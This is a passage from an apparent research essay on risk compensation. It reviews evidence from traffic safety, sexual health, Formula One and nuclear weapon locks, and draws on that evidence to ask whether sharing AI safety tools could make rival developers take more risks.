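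Raising trust could therefore help a great deal, but a gift is good evidence of goodwill only if a developer that planned to race would have been less willing to make it. The earlier table suggests that this is often a problem. The gift does the most good when the laggard is already gambling, but the leader then has purely selfish reasons to make it, so it is weak evidence of the leader's intentions. The gift is better evidence of goodwill when the laggard is holding back, because the leader loses something by making it, but it also gives the laggard a reason to stop waiting.

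## What happened in other fields when equipment became safer?

Models can show how a safety gain might disappear, but not how often it does. Researchers have compared the expected and actual effects of better protection for drivers, cyclists, patients and racing drivers. In 1938, before this research, Gibson and Crooks predicted that better brakes would not in themselves make driving safer, because a driver soon learns how quickly the car can stop and keeps the same relative safety margin. Vrolix (2006) quotes them at the start of *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, a review of the traffic evidence.

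To measure an offset, researchers must compare the equipment's effect in practice with the effect it would have if nobody changed their behaviour. The effect in practice is hard to isolate because people choose their own equipment. Careful drivers may buy safer cars, for example, and would have had fewer crashes anyway. The most reliable studies avoid this problem by assigning the equipment at random.

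### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) keep a car's wheels from locking during hard braking, so the driver can still steer. An analysis of German crash records had predicted that fitting them to every car would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested this by randomly assigning Munich taxi drivers to cars that were identical except for ABS.

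According to Vrolix, taxis with anti-lock brakes (ABS) crashed slightly more often than the others in data collected from 1981 to 1983, though the difference could have been due to chance. In a further year of records from the same company, the two groups did not differ in the number or severity of crashes overall, but the ABS taxis had more crashes on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

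A gain of 10 to 15% is hard to detect in one taxi fleet, so the crash records alone can't show that the drivers cancelled all of it. The best evidence of risk compensation is a comparison of driving styles in 1985 and 1986, which found that drivers with ABS went faster, took bends more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and more often got into situations where somebody had to act quickly to avoid a collision. The researchers attributed the lack of benefit partly to drivers paying less attention because they felt safer, and partly to drivers overestimating what the brakes could do.

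In Oslo, Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis on the road between the city and the airport. Taxis with ABS followed the car in front by 2.2 seconds on average and those without by 2.8 seconds, a difference of about 13 metres at 80 kilometres an hour. Cars were not assigned at random, but the shorter gaps are the kind of behaviour Gibson and Crooks had predicted.

Crash records for ordinary drivers are harder to interpret. Vrolix reports a study by Evans and Gerrish of two-car crashes in five American states. On wet roads, cars with ABS were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, so the two effects almost cancelled out. The increase in rear impacts probably has little to do with risk-taking. A car with ABS can stop faster than the car behind it expects or can match, so part of the increase came from only some drivers having the equipment. On dry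 roads, cars with ABS were 23% more likely to run into a moving car ahead, which does suggest that their drivers followed more closely or drove faster.

Farmer and colleagues found that American cars with antilock brakes were involved in fewer crashes that killed pedestrians, cyclists or people in other cars. But crashes that killed people in the cars with antilock brakes rose by 24%, and the increase was particularly large for rollovers and for cars that ran off the road. Drivers may have become bolder, or they may not have been used to being able to steer during an emergency stop. In a later study that included cars whose owners had chosen antilock brakes as an option, the only harmful effect that remained statistically significant was an increase in rollovers.

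Drivers can also become less careful because they overestimate what a device does, which is false confidence rather than risk compensation. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car a set time behind the one ahead, but the early systems did not detect stationary objects. In one simulator study, drivers who used it collided with stationary queues more often than drivers without it, even though the researchers had told them about its limits. In another, the system failed without warning and four of the twelve drivers hit the car in front. Drivers in both studies may have crashed without choosing to take more risk, because they believed the system was doing part of the task and had stopped doing it themselves.

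### Seat belts

The best evidence about seat belts comes from the United States, where states made wearing them compulsory at different times. New York was first, in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire followed over the next decade or so. Researchers can therefore compare changes in states that had just passed a law with changes in states that hadn't.

If seat belts make drivers more reckless, deaths should rise among pedestrians and cyclists, whom belts can't directly protect. Cohen and Einav (2003) tested this in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, using data on deaths and belt use from 1983 to 1997. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, which may explain why states with higher belt use also had more deaths among people outside cars. Cohen and Einav therefore looked only at the changes in belt use that the laws had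 produced. These had no significant effect on deaths outside cars, while deaths inside cars fell by about 0.13% for every 1% increase in belt use.

A small offset is still possible. On Cohen and Einav's estimates, a 1% increase in belt use could have raised deaths outside cars by as much as 0.2%. About 35,000 people a year were dying inside vehicles and about 5,000 outside them, so even at that upper limit, a 1% increase would have caused about 10 deaths outside cars and prevented about 47 inside them. The figure of 47 already accounts for any additional deaths of drivers and passengers from more reckless driving.

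Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the government's estimate of 5,536. Riskier driving could explain some of this gap, but deaths outside cars did not rise as would be expected if drivers had become much more reckless. Another possible reason is that cautious people are more likely to obey a seat-belt law. They would have crashed less often anyway, so belts would save fewer of them.

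*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with data up to 2019. It distinguished primary laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, from secondary laws, which let police fine an unbelted driver only after stopping them for something else. Primary laws cut deaths inside vehicles by 5 to 9%. The effect of secondary laws was weaker and depended on the method. In most versions of the analysis, neither type of law affected deaths outside vehicles, but when states with larger populations were given more weight, these deaths generally rose in states that had tightened a secondary law into a primary one.

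Peltzman's 1975 study used American data from 1947 to 1972 to project how many people would have died if the government had not required new safety features, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. He had no comparison between states with and without a law. In Chicago Booth Review, he recalled that his research assistant compared the projection with the actual death rate and could find no benefit. Fewer people were dying inside cars, but more pedestrians were dying and more crashes were damaging property.

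This method depends heavily on the projection. Other economists reached different conclusions from similar data, which shows that a single national trend can settle little. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that several other researchers had found large reductions in deaths inside vehicles. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the data to 1981 and found some offset, but much less than the equipment's benefit. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model with better data and found little or no offset. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, found a substantial but imprecisely estimated offset, and noted that the result depended partly on the mathematical form of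 the model.

Britain's experience fits Peltzman's account better. After a seat-belt law took effect at the end of January 1983, Harvey and Durbin found that 23% fewer car drivers were killed or seriously injured than expected, but that deaths rose by about 8% among pedestrians and 13% among cyclists. They were cautious about the cause, since one law in one country leaves many other explanations open. Later researchers using British data disagreed about how much of the increase was due to changes in the amount of driving.

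Experiments do show that a belt can change how a person drives. Streff and Geller had people drive go-karts, and those who started without a belt drove faster once they put one on. Janssen then asked Dutch drivers who never normally wore belts to wear one on a 105-kilometre motorway route. They sped up, and a follow-up showed that the change lasted and that they were also more inclined to follow closely. One of the go-kart researchers wrote in ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless?* that he was convinced risk compensation is real but does not cancel the benefit of protection. For example, he wrote, American football players take more risks in their padding but suffer far fewer injuries than they would without it. The two kinds of evidence are compatible if belts make people drive slightly faster but prevent much more harm than the extra speed causes.

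### Airbags and bicycle helmets

People often choose their own safety equipment, which can bias a study's results in either direction. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) studied 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, before the government required airbags in new cars. During that time, 271 of the drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 switched to one with antilock brakes. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on crashes or injuries. The researchers concluded that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips.

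The data are too thin to support such a firm conclusion. Only 16 of the crashes in the sample caused an evident injury or worse. The central estimate is that airbags cut the chance of such an injury by about 20%, but the margin of error ranges from a cut of about 70% to an increase of about 30%. Winston and colleagues infer a large offset because they compare the 20% with an official prediction of up to 40%. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they give that prediction as 20% for injuries and up to 40% for deaths. Compared with the 20% predicted for injuries, their central estimate shows no offset.

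They also found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy the new equipment, while drivers with traffic violations, young men and people on low incomes, whom insurers tend to regard as riskier, were not. When protection is voluntary, the people who want it most may be those who were already careful, and they also have the most caution to give up.

Cycling has a larger body of research. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies that tested whether cyclists take more risks when they wear a helmet. Eighteen found no support for the idea, three had mixed results, and two supported it. In ten studies, cyclists with helmets behaved more safely than cyclists without them. But most of these studies compared people who chose to wear helmets with people who didn't, so they may mainly show that careful people are more likely to wear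 helmets. Only three observed the same cyclists with and without a helmet, and none of those supported risk compensation.

In one of those three, Norwegian cyclists who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly when the researchers asked them to take it off, while cyclists who weren't used to helmets rode at the same speed either way. Esmaeilikia and colleagues argue that this isn't evidence of risk compensation, because slowing down without a helmet doesn't prove that putting one on makes people speed up. That reading is strict, since the regular wearers had clearly adjusted to being protected. But a developer that receives a safety tool is more like the cyclists who weren't used to helmets, and they didn't ride faster with one on.

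Both supporting studies came from the same British laboratory. For one of them, *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) told volunteers that they were testing an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. The volunteers then played a computer game in which they inflated a balloon. Those wearing helmets took more risks, although a helmet could not protect them from anything in the game. If the result is right, protective equipment can make people take more risks even where it offers no protection. Trammell's developer, who weighs each risk against its benefit, would not respond this way.

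### A vaccine and a daily pill

Doctors have worried about risk compensation mostly in sexual health. The human papillomavirus (HPV), which spreads through sex, can cause cancer, and some people feared that vaccinating girls against it would encourage riskier sex. *Effects of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination programmes on community rates*, a 2025 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, concluded with moderate certainty that vaccination probably does not increase sexual activity. The review measured sexual activity by counting other sexually transmitted infections, and some of its studies were very imprecise. One compared 493 vaccinated girls with 905 unvaccinated ones. Its best estimate was that vaccination cut the rate of chlamydia by about a third, but the range of uncertainty ran from a cut of 94% to a rate almost eight times as high.

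A Dutch survey found a more mixed pattern. *Changes in (risk) behavior and HPV knowledge among Dutch girls* followed 2,989 girls aged 16 and 17 for up to two years, although only about half completed the last questionnaire. Vaccinated girls were somewhat more likely to be sexually active and less likely to use a condom with a steady partner, but they had had slightly fewer partners. They were also more likely to drink alcohol and to live in cities, which the vaccine is unlikely to have caused, so much of the difference between the groups may have existed before vaccination.

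Trials of pills that prevent HIV, known as pre-exposure prophylaxis or PrEP, show how a study's design can hide risk compensation. In iPrEx, a randomised trial among men who have sex with men and transgender women, the pills cut new infections by 44% compared with a placebo. *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial* reports that participants did not take more sexual risks. But as *The Context of Sexual Risk Behaviour* explains, people in a placebo trial don't know whether they have the real pill or whether it works, so they have little reason to change their behaviour.

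The results differ when people know they are taking the real pill. *PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers* describes two earlier reviews. The first covered 18 studies of several groups, most of them randomised trials, and found no link between the pills and riskier sex. The second covered 16 studies of men who have sex with men, all of whom knew what they were taking, and most of these studies found more sex without condoms. The female sex workers in the paper, however, showed no sign of risk compensation. The effect can also be limited to one kind of behaviour. *Low use of condom and high STI incidence* reports that 110 PrEP users in Madrid used condoms less over two years but did not have more partners or take more drugs.

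Extra risk-taking probably falls far short of cancelling the protection that preventive pills give against HIV. In the iPrEx trial, the pills cut the risk of infection by 92% among people with detectable levels of the drug in their bodies. Someone with that much protection would have to be exposed to HIV about 12 times as often to return to their original risk. With 44% protection, less than twice as much exposure would be enough. A more effective safety tool is therefore much harder to offset, and its recipient may run out of ways to take more risk before offsetting it fully.

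But the pills do nothing against gonorrhoea or chlamydia, and the Madrid clinic saw many cases of both. People who gave up condoms lost a protection that had worked against several diseases. A narrow AI safety tool could have a similar effect. If it prevented one type of failure and the developer responded by deploying its system more widely, the chance of every other type of failure would go up.

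### Racing drivers

Unlike these people, racing drivers are trying to beat rivals, and they offset much more of the benefit of safer equipment. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examines Formula One from 1963 to 1973. Drivers became more reckless as the cars became safer, and the safety changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Drivers responded more strongly to changes that made a crash less likely to kill them than to safety improvements in general.

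The two firms on the frontier curve responded in much the same way. The Formula One estimate covers one sport in one decade, and its drivers had chosen an extremely dangerous job, so it can't show how rivals respond in general. It does show that riskier behavior can fully cancel a safety gain in practice, not only in a model.

### Why some offsets are larger than others

In a 2000 review of the evidence, Hedlund proposed four conditions that make risk compensation likely. People must notice the protection, and it must affect them, for instance by making a task easier or making them feel safer. They must also want something that taking more risk would bring, and be free enough to take that risk. If any of these conditions is missing, he expected little or no response.

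Elvik, a Norwegian traffic researcher, proposed a longer list. He suggested that people respond more if they had already adjusted to the danger. For example, only drivers who slowed down on a narrow road will speed up when it is widened. Slowing down is a form of restraint, which had the same role in the models. Elvik also expected people to respond more to larger improvements, and more to equipment that prevents accidents than to equipment that makes them less harmful.

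The table applies Hedlund's conditions to some of the cases. The entries about motives and limits are judgments, and the researchers did not measure them.

| Protection | How users notice it | What more risk would bring them | What limits them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS in Munich taxis | Every hard stop feels different | Shorter trips, and so more fares | Traffic law | No fall in crashes |
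| Seat belts under American state laws | They put the belt on, but the car drives the same | Slightly shorter trips | Traffic law | Fewer deaths in cars, little sign of harm to others |
| Safer Formula One cars | They know how deadly crashes are | A better place in the race | The limits of the car, and fear | No fall in casualties |
| HPV vaccine | Hardly at all after the injection | Little that the virus had been preventing | Parents, pregnancy, other infections | Probably no increase in sexual activity |
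| HIV pills, when users know they are real | They take one every day | Sex without condoms | Other infections | Often less condom use |

Seat belts and brakes make the most useful comparison because they are used in the same activity, on the same kind of road, under the same kind of law. Good brakes change how the car responds every time the driver stops hard, so the driver learns that it is safe to follow more closely. A seat belt makes no difference to driving until there is a crash. Lund and O'Neill argued in 1986 that this feedback is why drivers respond more to equipment that prevents crashes than to equipment that protects them in one. Sagberg and colleagues also found more compensation for antilock brakes than for airbags.

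Formula One doesn't fit this explanation, since its drivers responded most to changes that made crashes more survivable. Racing drivers know what happens in a high-speed crash and think about it far more than commuters do, so perhaps they don't need to feel the difference through the pedals. If so, compensation depends on whether users have a good idea of how much the danger has changed, and feedback is only one way to get it.

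People can notice a safety improvement and still have fewer accidents. Elvik found that lighting a dark road cut fatal accidents in darkness by 64% on average and accidents with injuries by 28%, even though drivers can hardly miss the new lights and have a reason to go faster on a well-lit road. About a fifth of the estimates he collected showed an increase in accidents, so the effect varies from place to place. On average, better visibility evidently helps drivers more than the extra speed hurts them.

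Tight control can stop people from taking more risk when equipment becomes safer, even if they notice the protection and would gain from the extra risk. Police don't enforce most traffic law rigorously, so drivers still make many small choices about speed and distance. An airline pilot flying a fixed schedule has far fewer such choices. Control can also limit one kind of risk but not another. A speed limit that every driver obeyed would stop them from using better brakes to go faster, but they could still follow other cars more closely.

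An AI developer is more like a taxi driver or a racing driver than an ordinary driver wearing a seat belt. It tests its systems, so it can often see what a safety method has changed. Releasing a better system sooner can earn it money and put it ahead of its rivals. Its freedom to respond depends on regulators and its own rules. The comparison has limits, because a driver makes hundreds of small decisions on every trip and usually notices a mistake at once, while a developer makes a few large decisions whose results may take months to appear.

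The length of a study matters too, but longer studies don't always show a larger offset. The Munich drivers were still driving differently in 1985 and 1986, several years after the trial began, so the novelty of a new car doesn't fully explain the change. But American seat-belt laws became more effective over time. In Anderson and colleagues' main estimates, a primary law cut deaths inside vehicles by about 5% in its first year and by nearly 9% after four years or more. The effect would have shrunk if drivers had gradually offset the benefit by taking more risks.

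### Does risk return to a fixed target?

The Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim than Peltzman. According to his theory of risk homeostasis, which he set out most fully in 1994, each person has a target level of risk that they are willing to accept, and constantly compares it with the risk they feel. If a road or a car becomes safer, they feel less risk than their target, so they take more until the two match. Wilde concluded that, in the long run, a country's accident rate depends on how much risk its people will tolerate, and that riskier behavior cancels the whole benefit of any safety measure that doesn't change this target.

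Wilde's supporters often cite Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. Deaths and injuries fell sharply, then returned to their earlier rate over about a year. Wilde argues that the unfamiliar roads felt dangerous, so drivers took more care until they got used to them. This is probably true, but it doesn't require drivers to have a fixed target level of risk. Driving on the right is not in itself much safer than driving on the left, so accidents would return to their old level under almost any theory once drivers stopped being nervous.

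Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis is much harder to reconcile with the evidence on seat belts, street lights and helmets, where the protection brought lasting gains or people did not respond by taking more risk. Evans and Graham studied belt laws in all 50 American states and rejected the theory because deaths inside cars fell by 8%, about what engineers had predicted. They did not reject risk compensation altogether, because they still found more deaths among cyclists and pedestrians in states with secondary laws.

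The Munich taxis and the Formula One drivers fit Wilde's theory, but they fit other explanations too. Trammell's developer that saw life without AI as no better than a catastrophe also kept its risk constant, though it wasn't aiming for any particular level. A few cases in which people fully offset a safety improvement therefore can't show that they have a target level of risk.

Nobody has a good way to measure the target level of risk, either. Elvik complained that Wilde doesn't explain how people set it or how a researcher could observe it. If accidents fall and stay down after a new law, a supporter can always reply that the law must have lowered the target, so the theory makes no prediction that accident data could contradict.

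Wilde's practical advice holds up better than his theory. He argued that lasting improvements require giving people a reason to want less risk, and he recommended rewarding them for avoiding accidents. In an article for the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia, Wilde describes two American mines that paid workers bonuses for this for 11 and 12 years. The number of days lost to accidents fell to about 11% of its original level at one mine and about 2% at the other, with no sign that the effect was wearing off. The savings were between 13 and 28 times the cost. Some of the fall might have come from workers not reporting minor injuries, a common worry with such schemes. The bonuses also depended on an employer who could count the accidents and gained money when there were fewer. Two rival AI developers have no common employer, so somebody else would have to give them an incentive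 to keep the safety gain.

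## What happened when nuclear rivals were offered safety technology?

Most of the equipment in the traffic and medical studies came from governments or manufacturers that weren't competing with the people they protected. Nuclear rivals are a closer match for rival AI developers. Since the early 1960s, American officials have several times decided whether to help a rival keep its warheads under control, and some feared that the help would make the rival bolder with its weapons.

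### Coded locks and flight sensors

American nuclear planners follow what insiders call the "always/never rule", under which a weapon must always explode when the president orders it to and never explode otherwise. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook on nuclear weapons, describes two devices that help prevent explosions the president hasn't ordered.

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that stops anyone from arming or launching a weapon until they enter the right code. The earliest ones were little more than combination locks. Later ones sit deep inside the warhead, and most shut down after a fixed number of wrong guesses. Sanger and Broad (2007) reported in the New York Times article *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* that some then set off a small explosion that ruins the warhead.

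An environmental sensing device works without a code. It keeps a weapon from arming until the weapon has gone through the stages of a real flight. A missile warhead, for example, should go through a hard push at launch, then free fall, then violent slowing as it re-enters the atmosphere. A warhead that has fallen off a lorry or been hidden in a garage by a thief has not gone through these stages.

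The sensor protects mainly against accidents, while the lock protects against unauthorized use, for example by a rogue officer, an ally's army or a terrorist group. Neither protects against a president who orders a launch because of a false alarm.

### Feaver's objection

Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studies how states control their nuclear weapons, raised the possibility that locks would encourage a state to keep its weapons assembled and at higher readiness. The argument has five steps.

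1. A state with few weapons keeps them in pieces, or keeps the warheads away from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them, partly because its leaders fear theft, accidents or a mutinous officer.
2. This caution has a military cost. Weapons in pieces take longer to use, and an enemy might destroy them before anyone puts them together.
3. With locks, the leaders can give complete weapons to the armed forces without giving them the power to fire.
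4. The leaders therefore assemble the weapons, spread them out and keep them ready.
5. Ready weapons bring dangers that a code can't prevent, such as accidents in transport and hasty launches in a crisis, and these outweigh the danger that the locks removed.

A hypothetical example shows how a lock that makes warheads safer could still lead to a higher risk of an accidental or unauthorized explosion. Suppose a state faces a 0.1% annual risk with its warheads in storage and a 1% risk with them mounted on missiles. A lock that removed 60% of the risk in either case would cut the storage risk to 0.04%. But if having the lock led the state to mount its warheads, the risk would be 0.4%, four times the original risk. The lock would have to remove at least 90% of the risk from mounted warheads to prevent an increase.

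Scott Sagan had a similar worry in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his debate with Kenneth Waltz. Sagan thought the United States might share security systems for storage sites, safer weapon designs and methods of vetting staff. But he warned that safer weapons could be highly counterproductive if they led new nuclear states to believe they could safely keep large arsenals on high alert. He favoured sharing only technology that did not also make the weapons quicker to use. He also thought the United States and Russia should become more like some of the new nuclear states, with very small arsenals, weapon components kept apart and civilians in charge of the warheads.

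Waltz held that even a possibility of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. If so, a few hidden warheads that could be assembled later would deter an enemy almost as well as missiles on alert. A state would then lose little by keeping its weapons unassembled, and its leaders would have little reason to respond to a lock by raising readiness. Sagan replied that governments don't decide so rationally, because armed forces have their own routines and interests, and officers tend to favour offensive plans. On his view, a state whose generals hold power might want ready weapons even if it could deter its enemies without them.

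### Locks in the American arsenal

The best-documented example of Feaver's mechanism comes from the United States. In the early 1960s, the country was placing nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe, where an allied army might have seized one. According to the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped these deployments until plans to fit locks were under way. The Executive Office of the President's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) describes the crash programme that followed. With the locks, the United States could spread its weapons more widely in Europe and still control them.

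Kennedy had held back because of the danger, and he relaxed once safety locks for the weapons were on their way. The locks also made it less dangerous if an ally seized a weapon, so it is hard to say whether the total risk rose or fell.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had worried that locks would make nuclear weapons less ready for use. They argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they thought readiness mattered more. Officers feared that a lock might fail in a crisis and leave them with a useless weapon. A lock can make each weapon slightly less dependable and still make leaders willing to deploy more of them.

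The armed forces could also install a lock and then defeat its purpose. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the Air Force worried that codes would not arrive in time and therefore set the code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, which crews confirmed from a checklist until 1977. The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman missile. If Blair was right, the Air Force kept its missiles ready without the protection the codes were meant to add.

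### Four decisions about sharing

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), compared four cases in which the United States considered giving a rival nuclear safety technology. It shared the technology with the Soviet Union in 1961–63 and with Russia in 1994–2007, but not with China in 1990–99 or Pakistan in 1998–2003. The degree of rivalry can't explain this pattern, because the Soviet Union received help in the years of the Berlin and Cuban missile crises.

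The Soviet Union received mainly the idea of the lock. In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech. According to RAND, the purpose was to reduce the risk of accidental or rogue launches, which would have hurt the United States as much as anyone. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing how a warhead worked. The Soviet Union later developed a similar system. Some accounts date the American offer to 1971.

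China asked for help with its own locks in the early 1990s. By then the locks were much more closely tied to warhead design. According to Sanger and Broad, the Clinton administration refused because its experts feared that the technology would improve Chinese warheads and reveal how American systems worked.

American and Chinese scientists did work together on other nuclear matters. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that China came late to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety and was eager to learn. But cooperation between the weapons laboratories collapsed in 1999 amid accusations of Chinese spying. Limited cooperation later resumed, and the two countries opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, rivalry has since derailed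 official talks, though experts from both sides met at the centre in July 2026.

Russia received much more help than the Soviet Union had. After the Soviet collapse, American officials worried about the security of Russian weapons and nuclear sites. In December 1994, the two governments agreed to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads, and both declassified some information to speed up the exchange.

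Pakistan carried out its first nuclear tests in 1998. American officials debated sharing security techniques with it that year and again after the attacks of September 2001, but never gave it locks for its nuclear weapons.

### Did readiness rise afterwards?

Feaver's argument predicts that a recipient with warheads in storage will start to mount them on missiles. The public record on this is thin.

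| State | American decision | Warheads at the time | Warheads later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Shared the idea of locks | Often apart from missiles | Many on missiles and ready to fire by the 1970s |
| China | Refused | Apart from missiles | Apart for decades, with a few perhaps on missiles by 2024 |
| Pakistan | Refused locks, gave other aid | Little known | Probably apart in peacetime |
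| Russia | Shared | Many on missiles and ready to fire | Many still ready, in a smaller arsenal |

Only the Soviet Union clearly moved from low to high readiness after American help. *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* (Kramer, 1995) describes how Soviet forces in Cuba in 1962 stored their warheads away from the missiles. The Space Review's *Unleashing hell* reproduces American satellite photographs from early 1966 that show Soviet R-16 missiles without warheads, but these are weak evidence of low readiness because crews were apparently moving the missiles to or from their launch pads. By the 1970s, the Soviet Union had many missiles in silos that it could launch within minutes.

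This change has other explanations. Newer Soviet missiles could stand fuelled in their silos for years, which made it practical to keep them ready. The United States also had a large force on alert, so Soviet leaders had a reason to match it even without learning about locks.

China's readiness seems to have risen too, without American locks. For decades it stored its warheads separately from its missiles, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute judged in 2024 that China might have begun to keep a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime. This suggests that a rival can reach higher readiness after being refused help, though it doesn't disprove Feaver's argument, because China may have built its own locks first.

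Pakistan's case is the hardest to interpret. Several American experts, cited by the Polish defence publication Altair, believe that President Musharraf, under heavy American pressure, split the arsenal among six secret bases in autumn 2001 and had some warheads dismantled, which would have lowered readiness. Outside experts believe that Pakistan later developed coded locks, and most think it still stores its warheads separately in peacetime. If they are right, the locks alone did not lead Pakistan to mount its warheads in peacetime. But Pakistan keeps these arrangements secret, and they could change quickly in a crisis.

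Russia's case can't be used to test the risk-compensation argument, because many of its missiles were ready to fire before the safety help arrived. Russia was like a developer already at its performance ceiling, with little restraint left to relax.

American officials also chose which states to help. If they were more willing to help a state whose missiles were already on alert, the lack of a bad response there is weak evidence of how a state that keeps its weapons disassembled would respond. Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, found that there was little analysis of how regional nuclear powers control their weapons, and that Feaver's and Sagan's work from just after the Cold War was still the most direct attempt to explain it.

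The evidence of a benefit is stronger. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile but could not launch the missiles because Russia controlled the codes. The locks kept a new government from immediately gaining a working arsenal. Ukraine agreed to give the weapons up in 1994. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want firm control, though, so they might have built such a system without hearing of the American one.

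### Why did Pakistan get no locks?

RAND and Ding give different accounts of the Pakistan decision. According to RAND, American policymakers were reluctant to share because they feared that greater control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, increasing the total risk. Ding found that officials thought the benefits of sharing outweighed the drawbacks, and that sharing failed because the two countries lacked technical cooperation and trust.

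Sanger and Broad interviewed American officials and nuclear experts and reported several reasons for the decision, none of which was higher readiness. In 1998, the Clinton administration still hoped to persuade Pakistan to give up its weapons. In both debates, atomic scientists favoured sharing, but officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that it would break American law and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. Some officials also feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons. The Pakistanis suspected that American locks might contain a secret "kill switch".

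The law was an obstacle, but American officials had found a way around it before. From the early 1970s, French scientists described their warhead designs to American scientists, who told them whether they were on the right track, a method known as "negative guidance" or "20 questions". Pakistan was a harder case because the Non-Proliferation Treaty counts only states that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers and forbids helping any other state acquire nuclear weapons. Negative guidance would also have required Pakistani scientists to describe their designs to foreigners, which Pakistan was unwilling to allow.

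The United States and Pakistan had little trust in each other, even over the aid that Pakistan accepted. Between 2001 and 2007, the United States spent almost $100 million on training, helicopters, night-vision goggles, fencing, surveillance systems and equipment for detecting and tracking nuclear material. Pakistan was often reluctant to show how or where it used the equipment, because it did not want to reveal where its weapons were. A former official in the programme said that "you are never sure what you really accomplished". Pakistan's Foreign Office called the New York Times report distorted and said that its "red lines" on such cooperation had always been clear, according to Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007).

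The accounts by RAND and Ding are compatible if officials worried about readiness but decided that other considerations mattered more. RAND also blames a lack of earlier contact for the failure to cooperate with Pakistan and China, even though circumstances favoured sharing. Ding's explanation fits the reporting better, so the Pakistan case is weak evidence that fear of risk compensation stopped a transfer. It is not evidence that the locks would have raised readiness, because Pakistan never received them.

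Supporters of sharing saw unauthorised use as the more urgent danger. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told Sanger and Broad that any country that acquired nuclear weapons should get the technology. Lewis (2007) recalled in *No PALs For Paks* that in 1999 a friend had cited that year's coup in Pakistan as a reason to declassify basic information about the locks. Locks would have helped against a thief or a rogue officer. Americans also feared, as Musharraf described in his memoir, that an extremist government might succeed him, and locks would have helped less in that case because the new government would probably have inherited the codes.

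The aid that Pakistan received may also have been less likely to encourage riskier behavior. Fences and surveillance make it safer to keep weapons in storage, whereas locks make it safer to hand out complete weapons. American officials chose the aid for legal and political reasons, but it largely matched Trammell's advice to protect the systems that a developer would deploy anyway. The helicopters were an exception, since they could have helped Pakistan move its weapons as well as guard them.

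### A lock for AI

Jason Matheny, who became head of RAND in 2022, has called for an AI equivalent of the permissive action link. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress set up, made the same call in 2021. Such a lock might prevent anyone from running a powerful model without permission, or keep a military system from acting until a commander approves.

As in the nuclear cases, rival AI developers share an interest in avoiding a disaster, and explaining a safety method can reveal something about design. RAND notes that mechanistic interpretability, which studies how AI models work on the inside, has in a few cases inspired more efficient systems that were no safer. A Chinese laboratory might also suspect an American safety tool of hiding a kill switch, and an American laboratory would probably suspect a Chinese tool of the same.

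RAND recommends that American and Chinese AI experts start building contacts now, and that they discuss incident reporting and risk management before any technical methods. It concedes that discussing even some of these subjects could encourage developers to take more risks, as seatbelts might encourage people to drive faster. In the nuclear cases, the help that revealed the least was also the easiest to share, as with the idea of a lock for nuclear weapons in 1962. But such an idea is useful only to a country that can build the lock itself, as the Soviet Union could.

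The comparison is weaker on restraint. A state can deter an enemy with unassembled warheads if the enemy knows the state could assemble them, but an AI system earns money only when somebody uses it. A developer that holds a system back gives up income and may lose customers to rivals, so it has a stronger reason than a nuclear state to relax as soon as a safety tool allows. For the same reason, it is less likely to be holding much back in the first place. Feaver's objection would therefore be strongest for an AI system that a developer had finished but thought too dangerous to release, because a good safety tool might be all the developer needed to release it.

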